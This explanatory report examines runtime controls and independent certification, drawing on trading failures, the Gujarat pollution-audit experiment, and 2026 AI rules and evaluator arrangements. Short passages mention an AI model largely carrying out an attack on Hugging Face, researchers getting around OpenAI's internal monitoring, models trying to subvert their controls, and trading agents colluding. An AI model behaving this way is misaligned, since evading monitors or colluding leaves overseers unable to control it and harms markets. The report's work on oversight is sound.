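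The same missing data affected the box the trader used to check the order's size. The system substituted a price of minus one, so the box showed minus 58 million, close enough to the expected number that the trader didn't question it. A fail-closed system would have blocked the basket until a real price was available.

The warning about the total was also at the bottom of a list of 711 messages, and the screen showed 18 at a time. Sixty-five of them reported blocks that the trader couldn't override. The rest were warnings, and the trader could dismiss them all without scrolling. This is an extreme form of the approval fatigue that worries designers of AI agents.

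One of Citigroup's controls suspended sales of a share once its price had moved by a set percentage. Citigroup weakened this control during the market turmoil of March 2020 by raising the percentage from 5% to 15%, and didn't review it again until after the 2022 error. The change may have been sensible at the time, but it should have had an expiry date.

The trading algorithm probably limited the damage as much as some of the controls did. It was set to spread its sales over the day, which gave the trader time to notice that something was wrong. Citigroup's monitoring teams helped less. One team didn't pass on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Another sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders, then followed up four hours later.

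The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million, more than the error had cost. The Prudential Regulation Authority had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018, and Citigroup's own auditors had also found weaknesses. Citigroup fixed most of these problems, but it still had no basket limit in May 2022. The automatic blocks stopped more than half of the orders immediately. The regulator didn't stop the orders, although it was independent, had access to the firm, could fine it and had known about weaknesses in its controls for four years.

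### Controls run by the exchange

A broker can check only its own orders and those of its customers. An exchange receives orders from many firms and answers to none of them individually, so its controls are more independent. It can reject an order that is too large and use price bands, trading halts and kill switches.

Price bands prevent trades too far from a share's recent price. For most large US companies, the usual band is 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. If trading remains at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, it pauses for five minutes. A circuit breaker halts the whole US stock market for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. A kill switch cancels one firm's open orders and prevents it from sending more, while other firms can keep trading.

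The best-known evidence that a short pause can help comes from 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell by more than 5% in minutes and then recovered. During the fall, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system automatically paused trading in a major stock-index future for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. In March 2020, the circuit breaker for a 7% fall halted the US market on four days, and the fall did not reach 13% on any of them. Neither episode proves that a halt stopped the decline, because nobody knows how prices would have moved without it.

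Halts can also make a fall worse, because traders who expect the market to close have a reason to sell first. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both limits on two of the scheme's first four days, and the second of those trading days lasted less than half an hour. The regulator then suspended the scheme. Because the two limits were so close together, the first pause may have served mainly as a warning to sell before the market closed.

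Price bands caused a different problem on 24 August 2015, when they triggered nearly 1,300 trading pauses in US shares and exchange-traded funds (funds that trade like shares). A fund is harder to value when trading in its holdings stops, and some funds fell much further than the shares they owned.

Blocking a single order can have side effects. In 2018 a Citigroup customer wanted to move 3.5 million shares from another bank, which required Citigroup to buy and sell the same number at the closing price. The two orders should have cancelled out, but the exchange rejected both because each exceeded its €20 million limit. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, staff noticed only the rejected purchase, split it in two and resubmitted 2 million shares' worth with no price limit. The matching sale never went through, so the purchase pushed up the closing price, and Citigroup lost $2.7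 million when the price fell back the next morning.

The exchange's limit had worked as designed, but the exchange could not tell that the two orders belonged together. An exchange would also have lacked the context to deal well with Knight's orders. Most of them would have looked ordinary on their own, and a price band might not have stopped them in most of the 154 stocks. Knight's own software had the customers' original orders, so it could have detected the fault much more easily.

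### When many agents sell at once

The market access rule applies to an order whether a person, an ordinary program or an AI agent produced it. An agent's orders through a US broker would have to pass the same checks that should have applied to Knight's router. So far, few financial firms appear to give agents the freedom to trade. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 80% of respondents used AI agents but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy. Even counting future plans, fewer than 10% expected agents to take actions such as making trades or starting payments. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that the detailed findings rest on 105 UK firms and don't represent the whole sector.

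Regulators are more worried about the AI agents that may come next. In *Agents of change*, a 2026 speech, Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, expects agents to devise and carry out trading strategies. She warns in The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* that agents could deepen a market fall if they respond to the same event in the same way.

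A broker's limits offer little protection when many firms' agents react in the same way. Suppose 100 firms each allow an agent to sell up to $50 million of shares, and the same piece of news leads every agent to sell the full amount. The market has to absorb $5 billion of sales, even though every order is within its firm's limit. This is like the agent that made twenty payments of £499, except that no single firm could track the total. Similar reactions are more likely when firms use the same suppliers. Lewis Silkin reports that three companies accounted for 54% of the relationships with AI model suppliers among firms in the UK survey.

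An exchange can see the combined effect on prices, which is why Breeden raises the possibility of market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches for faulty AI models. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to study whether agents follow one another in this way. A market-wide halt would also stop traders who had good reasons to buy or sell. If agents learned to sell when a halt looked likely, they could cause the same rush as in China, but faster.

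Some harmful behaviour might not move prices sharply. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has warned that trading agents could collude (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Two agents that learned to keep prices slightly too high could stay within every price band and spending limit.

The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally. He gave a broader warning in an August letter to the G20 governments, which noted the growing autonomy of advanced AI models (Dayanc, 2026, *Bank of England governor warns advanced AI could pose risks to global*). His main concern was that they could make cyberattacks faster and cheaper, not that they would trade badly. In November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report*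 (2026) cited recent incidents as evidence that both single agents and groups of them are hard to control.

The FSB consulted in June 2026 on how financial firms should use AI. The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* reports that its non-binding proposals included clear limits on what agents may do and human approval for transactions above a certain size. The FSB also suggested that firms might treat agents as "synthetic employees" in their personnel procedures. In October, it published guidance with 12 recommended practices (Lai, 2026, *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*).

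Human approval above a threshold suits the invoice agent, which might need it a few times a week. People can't approve each trade by a program that sends 1,000 orders a second, so they have to approve the program's limits in advance. Human approval can also fail, as it did when Citigroup's trader clicked "OK" on $196 billion.

Britain's FCA said in October that it wasn't yet seeking new powers over AI. According to Legal 500, the FCA plans to work with the industry on a framework for agents' identity and delegated authority, and to extend its incident-reporting rules to serious AI failures and near misses. Such reports could alert a regulator to events like Knight's $7.5 million loss in 2011. But Citigroup told the Prudential Regulation Authority about its 2018 trading error and the repairs that followed, and four years later its London desk still had no limit on the value of a basket.

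## Does it matter who chooses and pays the certifier?

Knight Capital's chief executive certified the firm's own controls in good faith, five months before they failed. A firm that wants a more convincing certificate can hire an outsider to examine its controls, but it usually chooses and pays that outsider, who may lose the work by being strict. Researchers have measured the effect of this arrangement in several industries, and the strongest evidence comes from factories in western India.

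### An experiment with pollution auditors

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory hires a certified audit firm, which visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the air and waste water, and reports to the state regulator. On paper, the rules barred a firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row and let the regulator withdraw the firm's certification for inaccurate reports.

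Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They took all 473 factories that the rule covered in two industrial regions and chose about half at random. For that half, they made four changes over two years:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
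2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of taking real measurements.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, called back-checks. The colleges never competed for these audits.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks.

The other factories went on hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges made unannounced visits to a sample of these factories too.

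Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of their readings in a narrow band just below the limit, where the back-checks found only 19%. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors had fabricated data. Audit prices also support this conclusion, since factories paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit that would have cost around 40,000 to do properly at a textile plant, the most common type in the sample.

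Across all pollutants, 29% of the ordinary auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The reform cut this share by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more violations at the factories that weren't paying them. The improvement therefore didn't depend on attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, factories in the reformed group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. For one common measure of organic waste in water, where a standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre, that would be a fall of about 43 milligrams, more than the legal limit of 30. But the average reading was 191, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose.

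The dirtiest factories made nearly all the reductions. They had the most to fear from honest reports, because the regulator mostly reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for extreme violations. The size of the average fall is uncertain, since it depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping the highest readings reduced the estimated fall to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

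Nobody can tell from the experiment which of the four changes had the largest effect, because every factory in the reformed group received all four. Each change probably depended on the others. If nobody checked their work, auditors could have taken a higher fee without doing better audits. With back-checks alone, factories would still have chosen their auditors, so auditors would still have wanted a reputation for leniency. And even a randomly assigned auditor can't afford to take measurements that the fee doesn't cover.

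Two findings offer evidence about individual parts of the reform, though it is weaker than the evidence for the main results. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation in the reformed group but not in the other group. Auditors who had recently had a reading back-checked also became more accurate at the ordinary factories, perhaps because they realised that someone might check them there too.

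A regulator could use a similar package for auditors of AI agents, but the back-checks would be harder. An engineer can return to the same chimney ten days later with the same instrument. A second team repeating a test of the invoice agent would need the same model version, tools and settings, and the developer may have changed any of these.

### Who pays for credit ratings

A rating agency grades bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors once paid for these grades. Moody's began charging borrowers instead in 1970, and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For four years, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds, with borrowers paying Moody's and investors still paying S&P.

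*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared S&P's ratings with Moody's ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower while it charged investors, but rose to match Moody's after it began charging borrowers. In a summary of the research, Jiang and colleagues put the average rise at about a fifth of a rating category. This reduced the borrower's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, worth $51,000 a year in 1974.

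The method of payment wasn't randomly assigned, and higher ratings aren't necessarily wrong, since S&P may have been too harsh before. But its ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring larger fees or that had lower credit quality, where the borrower had more to gain from a better grade. A general correction for harshness would probably have raised the ratings of other bonds too. The rise was also modest, and nothing like the invented readings in Gujarat.

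The length of a company's relationship with its credit rating agency may matter too. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) found that companies with longer relationships had better ratings than otherwise similar companies, but did not default less often. The advantage was greater for companies that had more reason to pressure the agency or manipulate the information they gave it. Investors seem to have noticed, since they paid less for these companies' bonds.

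Some separation between teams within a rating agency can help. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of one agency's ratings of complex bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was further from the sale than the team that dealt with new business, and it judged the ratings more accurately. The gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

### Banks that grade their own loans

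A bank has to fund part of its lending with its owners' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. Under model-based regulation, a bank uses its own model to estimate how likely each borrower is to default, and a lower estimate lets it hold less capital. This is a form of self-certification, because the bank supplies the estimates even though supervisors approve the models. Those estimates directly affect the bank's costs.

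Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, examined individual loans in Germany and found that banks systematically underreported risk. In an earlier version of the paper, actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the banks' models predicted. If a model predicted 200 defaults among 10,000 loans, the bank would see 250 to 300. Loans made under the model-based approach defaulted more often than other loans, even though the rules treated them as less risky.

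Banks underreported risk more when they gained more from doing so. Honest error alone, such as a flawed model or a forecast that missed a downturn, would not explain this pattern.

In a review, Behn and colleagues (2025) see advantages in simpler rules such as a leverage ratio, which requires a bank to hold a minimum amount of capital relative to its total assets, whatever its model predicts. Like the £500 payment limit, a leverage ratio is crude because it treats a safe loan the same as a risky one, but the bank can't meet it by producing a more optimistic estimate of its risk.

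### Inspecting the auditors

A public company in the United States chooses and pays its own auditor. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has inspected auditors' work, so they know that someone else may review their files. Public companies and brokers fund most of the PCAOB's work through a compulsory fee, and they cannot choose a more lenient inspector.

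Some foreign governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries, even when the auditors' clients had registered with the US regulator. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared these auditors with foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also manipulated reported earnings less.

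The two groups had shown no observable difference before inspections began, which makes it more likely that inspection caused the change. But the groups were not assigned at random, because governments decided who was open to inspection, and an increase in warnings does not necessarily mean the warnings became more accurate.

Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, found that a foreign auditor's audits improved after its first inspection, even for clients with no US listing. The improvement went beyond what the threat of inspection had already achieved. As with the back-checks in Gujarat, checking some of an auditor's work may improve the rest.

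The PCAOB's *Looking to the Future* explains that the board can also encourage a firm to make real improvements by keeping its criticisms of the firm's quality control private in return. But investors may then never learn how bad the problem was.

The PCAOB, which inspects audit firms, took fewer enforcement actions in 2025 than in 2024, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*. In January 2026 the SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, approved a PCAOB budget of $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before. Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, reports a further cut for 2027, which still needed the SEC's approval. SEC chairman Paul Atkins argued that fiscal discipline and effective regulation go together.

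The SEC also appointed a new PCAOB chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, and three other board members. Logothetis spent forty years at EY, one of the largest firms the PCAOB inspects, so he presumably knows better than most outsiders where auditors cut corners. Careers like his also make people worry that a regulator will see things the industry's way, though his career is not evidence that he does.

Logothetis wants inspections to concentrate on each firm's system of quality control and to use reviews of individual audits to confirm how the system works in practice. In CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections*, he criticises judging a whole firm from a limited set of files. Vien reports in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* that the SEC approved changes to the rule on these systems on 2 November 2026. The rule requires firms to design their own quality controls and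 report on them every year.

His criticism is fair, because inspectors can't learn much about thousands of other audits from a few files. But the evidence from Gujarat is a reason for caution, because the written system there looked sound and people discovered the false readings only by measuring the pollution again. Much will depend on how many files inspectors still open. In CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair Jim Logothetis addresses the board's credibility problem*, Logothetis says the number could even rise.

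It is also unclear who will punish bad audits. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) suggests that a new SEC enforcement group may take over much of the enforcement. The law keeps PCAOB cases confidential until they end, and the SEC's chief accountant said that audit firms prolong them to delay disclosure. But the PCAOB hasn't given up the role, and in November it reorganised its enforcement staff into five specialised units (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026, *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement*). Umesh reports that the PCAOB plans to focus on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. That would save money, but a careless auditor could go unpunished until a client collapses.

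### How a client can influence its certifier

A client can weaken a certificate without bribing anyone, and the certificate may still be accurate about everything the auditor saw. Suppose the invoice agent's developer hires an audit firm. If the firm is strict, the developer can give next year's contract to another firm. The developer can also ask the firm to test payments but leave out a new feature that lets the agent add suppliers, or hand over only the records of successful tests.

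| What the client can do | What can counter it | What the evidence suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a strict certifier, or hint that it might | Someone else assigns the certifier and fixes the fee; a time limit forces rotation | Assignment was part of the package that worked in Gujarat; the existing three-year limit had not prevented false reports |
| Narrow the scope | A regulator or standard sets what the certifier must examine | Gujarat prescribed the audit's format; OpenAI chose which dates outside researchers could examine after the Hugging Face attack |
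| Withhold evidence | A legal right of access, with penalties for refusal | Auditors did better work where the PCAOB had access to them; about three in ten Gujarat factories filed no audit in a given year, although some had closed or disputed that the rule applied |
| Accept a false or careless report | Random re-inspection; liability for the certifier | Back-checks exposed the false readings in Gujarat; the threat of losing certification had done little without them |

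Rotation limits how close a certifier can get to its client, and Mählmann's results suggest that closeness matters. But if the client picks the replacement, the new certifier has the same reason to be lenient. Any new certifier also has to learn the client's business from the beginning. When the United States reformed auditing in 2002, three former SEC chairmen supported mandatory auditor rotation, but Congress did not adopt it.

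Liability depends on someone finding the mistake. Suppose a certifier would gain *G* from a false report and lose *L* if caught, and the chance of being caught is *p*. It has a financial reason to be honest only if

> *p* × *L* > *G*

In Gujarat *L* was large because an audit firm could lose its certification. But the regulator thought the audits were useless and barely reviewed them, so *p* was close to zero. If back-checks raise *p* to one in five, the penalty only has to exceed five times the gain. Re-inspection and liability therefore work much better together than separately.

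A right of access helps only if the certifier knows what to ask for, which the FAA did not in the case of MCAS.

### What independent certifiers do worse

An outsider usually knows less than the company's own staff, as the FAA did with Boeing. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning a certifier for more than a year if it needs a long time to understand a client. Random assignment also requires a pool of competent certifiers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but probably far fewer organisations can thoroughly test the most advanced AI models.

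Honest audits also cost more. The reformed fee in Gujarat was 45,000 rupees, nearly twice what factories had been paying. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the whole reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of $7,300. They call these figures far from definitive, partly because they counted only some of what factories spent on reducing pollution.

Changing who pays can replace one bias with another. An investor who owns a bond may want a high rating, while one betting against it may want a low one. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) presents preliminary evidence that raters paid by investors favour their clients' positions. This bias was weaker when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who were better able to scrutinise a rating.

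Public inspectors have their own weaknesses. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, list scarce resources, slow bureaucracy, political pressure and capture by the industry as reasons the PCAOB might not improve on the peer reviews it replaced. The Gujarat experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues accept that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors they checked.

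Some clients want a strict certifier because a certificate is worth more if other people believe it. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy charged higher prices even in Gujarat. In the United States, the directors who oversee company audits told the PCAOB that its inspection reports help them evaluate their auditors.

Reputation works best when outsiders eventually discover whether the certifier was right. Bond investors find out when a borrower defaults. A company that buys an AI agent might never learn about an unauthorised action that the agent's auditor overlooked, particularly if the harm fell on someone else. The White House accord of September 2026 leaves AI companies free to choose their auditors, so it would rely heavily on reputation to keep those auditors rigorous.

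### Between inspections

An auditor in Gujarat spent about three days a year at each factory, on dates arranged in advance, so the factory could run its filters on those days and switch them off afterwards. The unannounced back-checks made this riskier, but no auditor was there to stop the pollution the rest of the year. Emissions fell because managers expected honest reports to lead to penalties.

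That kind of deterrence suits cases where harm builds up slowly and the people responsible will still be around to face penalties. It is much less useful against a fault that nobody knows about. Knight's 45 minutes of faulty trading fell between one annual certificate and the next. An independent certifier could have warned the firm beforehand about its disconnected account limit, but could not have blocked the orders once the faulty trading began.

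For the invoice company, an independent certifier could look for ways around the payment gateway, confirm that the limit is set to $10,000, and return unannounced to check whether anyone has changed it. But the certifier won't be there when the $48,000 bill arrives, so the gateway has to hold the payment.

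## What do AI rules now require?

None of the AI rules in force or pending at the end of 2026 would require the invoice company to route its payments through a gateway. Most require a declaration by the developer or an outside audit, and few require runtime enforcement.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers that each company should have:

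1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and use, and make sure they don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

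Only the first layer can stop a model from doing something, and the company runs it. The other three check the first layer or one another.

The accord is voluntary. It has no penalties and no supervising agency, as National Law Review explains, and it does not set auditor qualifications, independence standards or testing methods, or require publication of the results. It also does not specify what the board committee must do when an auditor reports a serious problem.

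The accord's wording is also weak. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* is by a former official at the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. By law, that committee's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord's signatories only "believe" that each company "should" have the four layers, and nobody can prove a breach of that. They use "will" only when promising to meet regularly and develop standards. For the invoice agent, "We believe agents should respect spending limits" would commit the company to nothing, whereas anyone with access could test "the gateway will refuse any payment above $10,000 that the manager has not approved".

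### Could the trade regulator enforce it?

In response to the missing penalties, the Cato Institute argues that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue companies that break public promises. US law prohibits deceptive business practices, so a company that falsely told customers an independent auditor had tested its controls would face a real legal risk.

The argument is stronger for specific claims like that one than for the accord itself, because the accord states beliefs, which are hard to violate. The remedy is also slow, since for a first deception the FTC can usually obtain an order against repeating it but not a civil fine. It can seek fines if the company then violates the order.

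FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). He is also a vice chair of the White House task force on AI, which is considering how existing liability laws apply to the companies. Former FTC chair Lina Khan told ABC News that self-regulation by large technology companies had been "a proven failure" and called on Congress to act (*Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026).

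### Who counts as an auditor?

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls it is judging. Another might agree on a scope too narrow to cover the main risks, and customers might then read a favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest, published methods and independent review of the auditors' work.

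Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain from a rule that only qualified firms could do them. But National Law Review notes the same gaps, and so does Wheeler (2026), who argues in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The Gujarat experiment suggests that this freedom matters a great deal, since factories there could satisfy a much more detailed audit rule with invented readings.

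### What followed by December

Trump announced the task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the task force has 120 days to deliver a report on AI's risks and opportunities. According to Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026), it adopted its charter in mid-October and first met later that month.

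The accord acquired its first deadlines on 3 December, when officials met representatives of the six signatories. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the dates from the White House statement:

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for internal controls |
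| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These are more useful than the original text because somebody can check them. On 1 January, for example, a journalist can ask each company to name its auditor. Oddly, though, the auditors are due a month before the standards they would presumably test against. Those standards are also internal, so an auditor can find that a company meets its own standard even if the standard is too low, much as Merrill Lynch's trading software correctly enforced limits that were far too high.

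### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Two of the signatories had already promised more. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same pledge and spoke of "employee-like access".

The case for putting evaluators inside a company rests partly on timing. Outsiders used to test a model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and testing the model alone cannot reveal those. Apollo has a financial interest because it is paid for this kind of work, but the dates support its point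 about timing, since an unreleased research model carried out most of the July attack.

Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving an outside evaluator employee-level access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Six employees of METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, now have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

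Most of the other evaluators get less. CNA describes three tiers of evaluators, and only METR is in the highest. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, investigate one narrow matter and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to regulators' practice of stationing examiners inside large banks, and admits that the parallel is imperfect. Anthropic chose METR and no law obliges it to keep METR, whereas a bank can't choose its examiners or send them away.

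The number of people also differs. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a leading AI laboratory, because they will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He is probably right that they will miss a lot, and they cannot establish that no faults remain. But small teams can still find serious faults. Two outside researchers found a way around OpenAI's internal monitoring in less than three weeks.

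OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their projects are narrower than METR's work at Anthropic:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that they will look for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors.
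- **METR** will assess alignment and monitoring, concentrating on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says it wants to know how well those tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.
- **Goodfire** will analyse models while they are training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, though it will also publish what it finds.

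Critics do not think this fulfils Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside researchers on the Hugging Face attack, lost his job there and now says the company overpromised in September and is quietly abandoning its promise.

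OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. The limit on conversations is the most worrying, because an employee who knows something is wrong may not want the company to find out before the assessor does.

Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI has plausibly met its commitment under the accord, which asks only for an independent assessment, but has not met Altman's commitment to employee-level access. That seems right. Anthropic has largely carried out its pledge with one organisation, and OpenAI has begun something smaller. OpenAI did agree to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers of the report should be able to learn some of what Apollo was not allowed to see.

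Neither company has announced that an evaluator can halt a training run. An evaluator who noticed a problem would still have to persuade the company to act.

### State laws

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing severe risks and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act doesn't require an outside audit, so the state will mainly see what developers write about themselves. But false statements are punishable, so these declarations provide stronger assurance than those made under the accord.

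Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. Their value will depend on who chooses the auditor and whether anyone repeats part of the work, as in the Gujarat back-checks.

SB 813, one of two California bills concerning AI auditors, would in its 2025 version have had the state approve private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but developers that earned it would have gained some protection in lawsuits. Developers could look for the most lenient certifier, and the state would need to withdraw approval from lax ones to prevent this.

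AB 1405, in its 2025 version, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report their misconduct. Of these measures, it comes closest to answering Desai's objection. A register identifies auditors and keeps a record of complaints against each one, but it can't show whether a particular audit was accurate.

### When the EU lets a company assess itself

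The European Union's AI Act has been law since 2024. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems.

A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that other EU laws require an outside body to assess, such as many medical devices. It can also be high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its purpose. The list includes sorting job applications, grading students and judging whether a person is creditworthy. Paying a company's invoices isn't on the list, but an agent that the same company built to decide which consumers may buy on credit would be high-risk.

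Article 43 determines who assesses a high-risk system before it goes on the market. A notified body is an outside organisation that a national authority has designated to do these assessments.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Most uses in Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit | The provider |
| Biometric systems, if the provider has fully applied official standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
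| Biometric systems, if those standards don't exist or the provider hasn't fully applied them | A notified body |
| AI in products that already need outside assessment | The body that assesses the product, under that product's own law |

So for most listed uses, the EU relies on self-certification. The provider checks its own quality system and technical documents, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the system. A provider can also decide that a listed system isn't high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, as long as it documents its reasons.

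A notified body's certificate lasts at most four years for an Annex III system and five for a product, with audits in between. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, regardless of who did the first one. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. A developer that replaced the model inside its credit agent without having planned to would probably need a new assessment. This requirement avoids part of the problem with the 737 MAX, where a function gained power between reviews, but the provider often decides whether a change is substantial.

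### Logs and stop buttons

Article 12 of the Act also requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months.

Article 14, on human oversight, comes closer to runtime enforcement. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, resist the tendency to trust it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. Deployers must assign competent people to this task and suspend the system if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

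The person who can stop the system usually works for the deployer, and Article 14 does not require anyone to approve each decision. If the credit agent wrongly rejected 300 applicants overnight, the company could comply with the oversight rule and still not notice until morning. Knight Capital's staff could also switch off their router, but it took them 45 minutes to do so.

National authorities can order a company to correct a high-risk system, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Fines for breaking the main duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms.

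The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products will now apply from 2 August 2028.

### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Providers must document how they made each model. If a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls a systemic risk, they must also test it themselves, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

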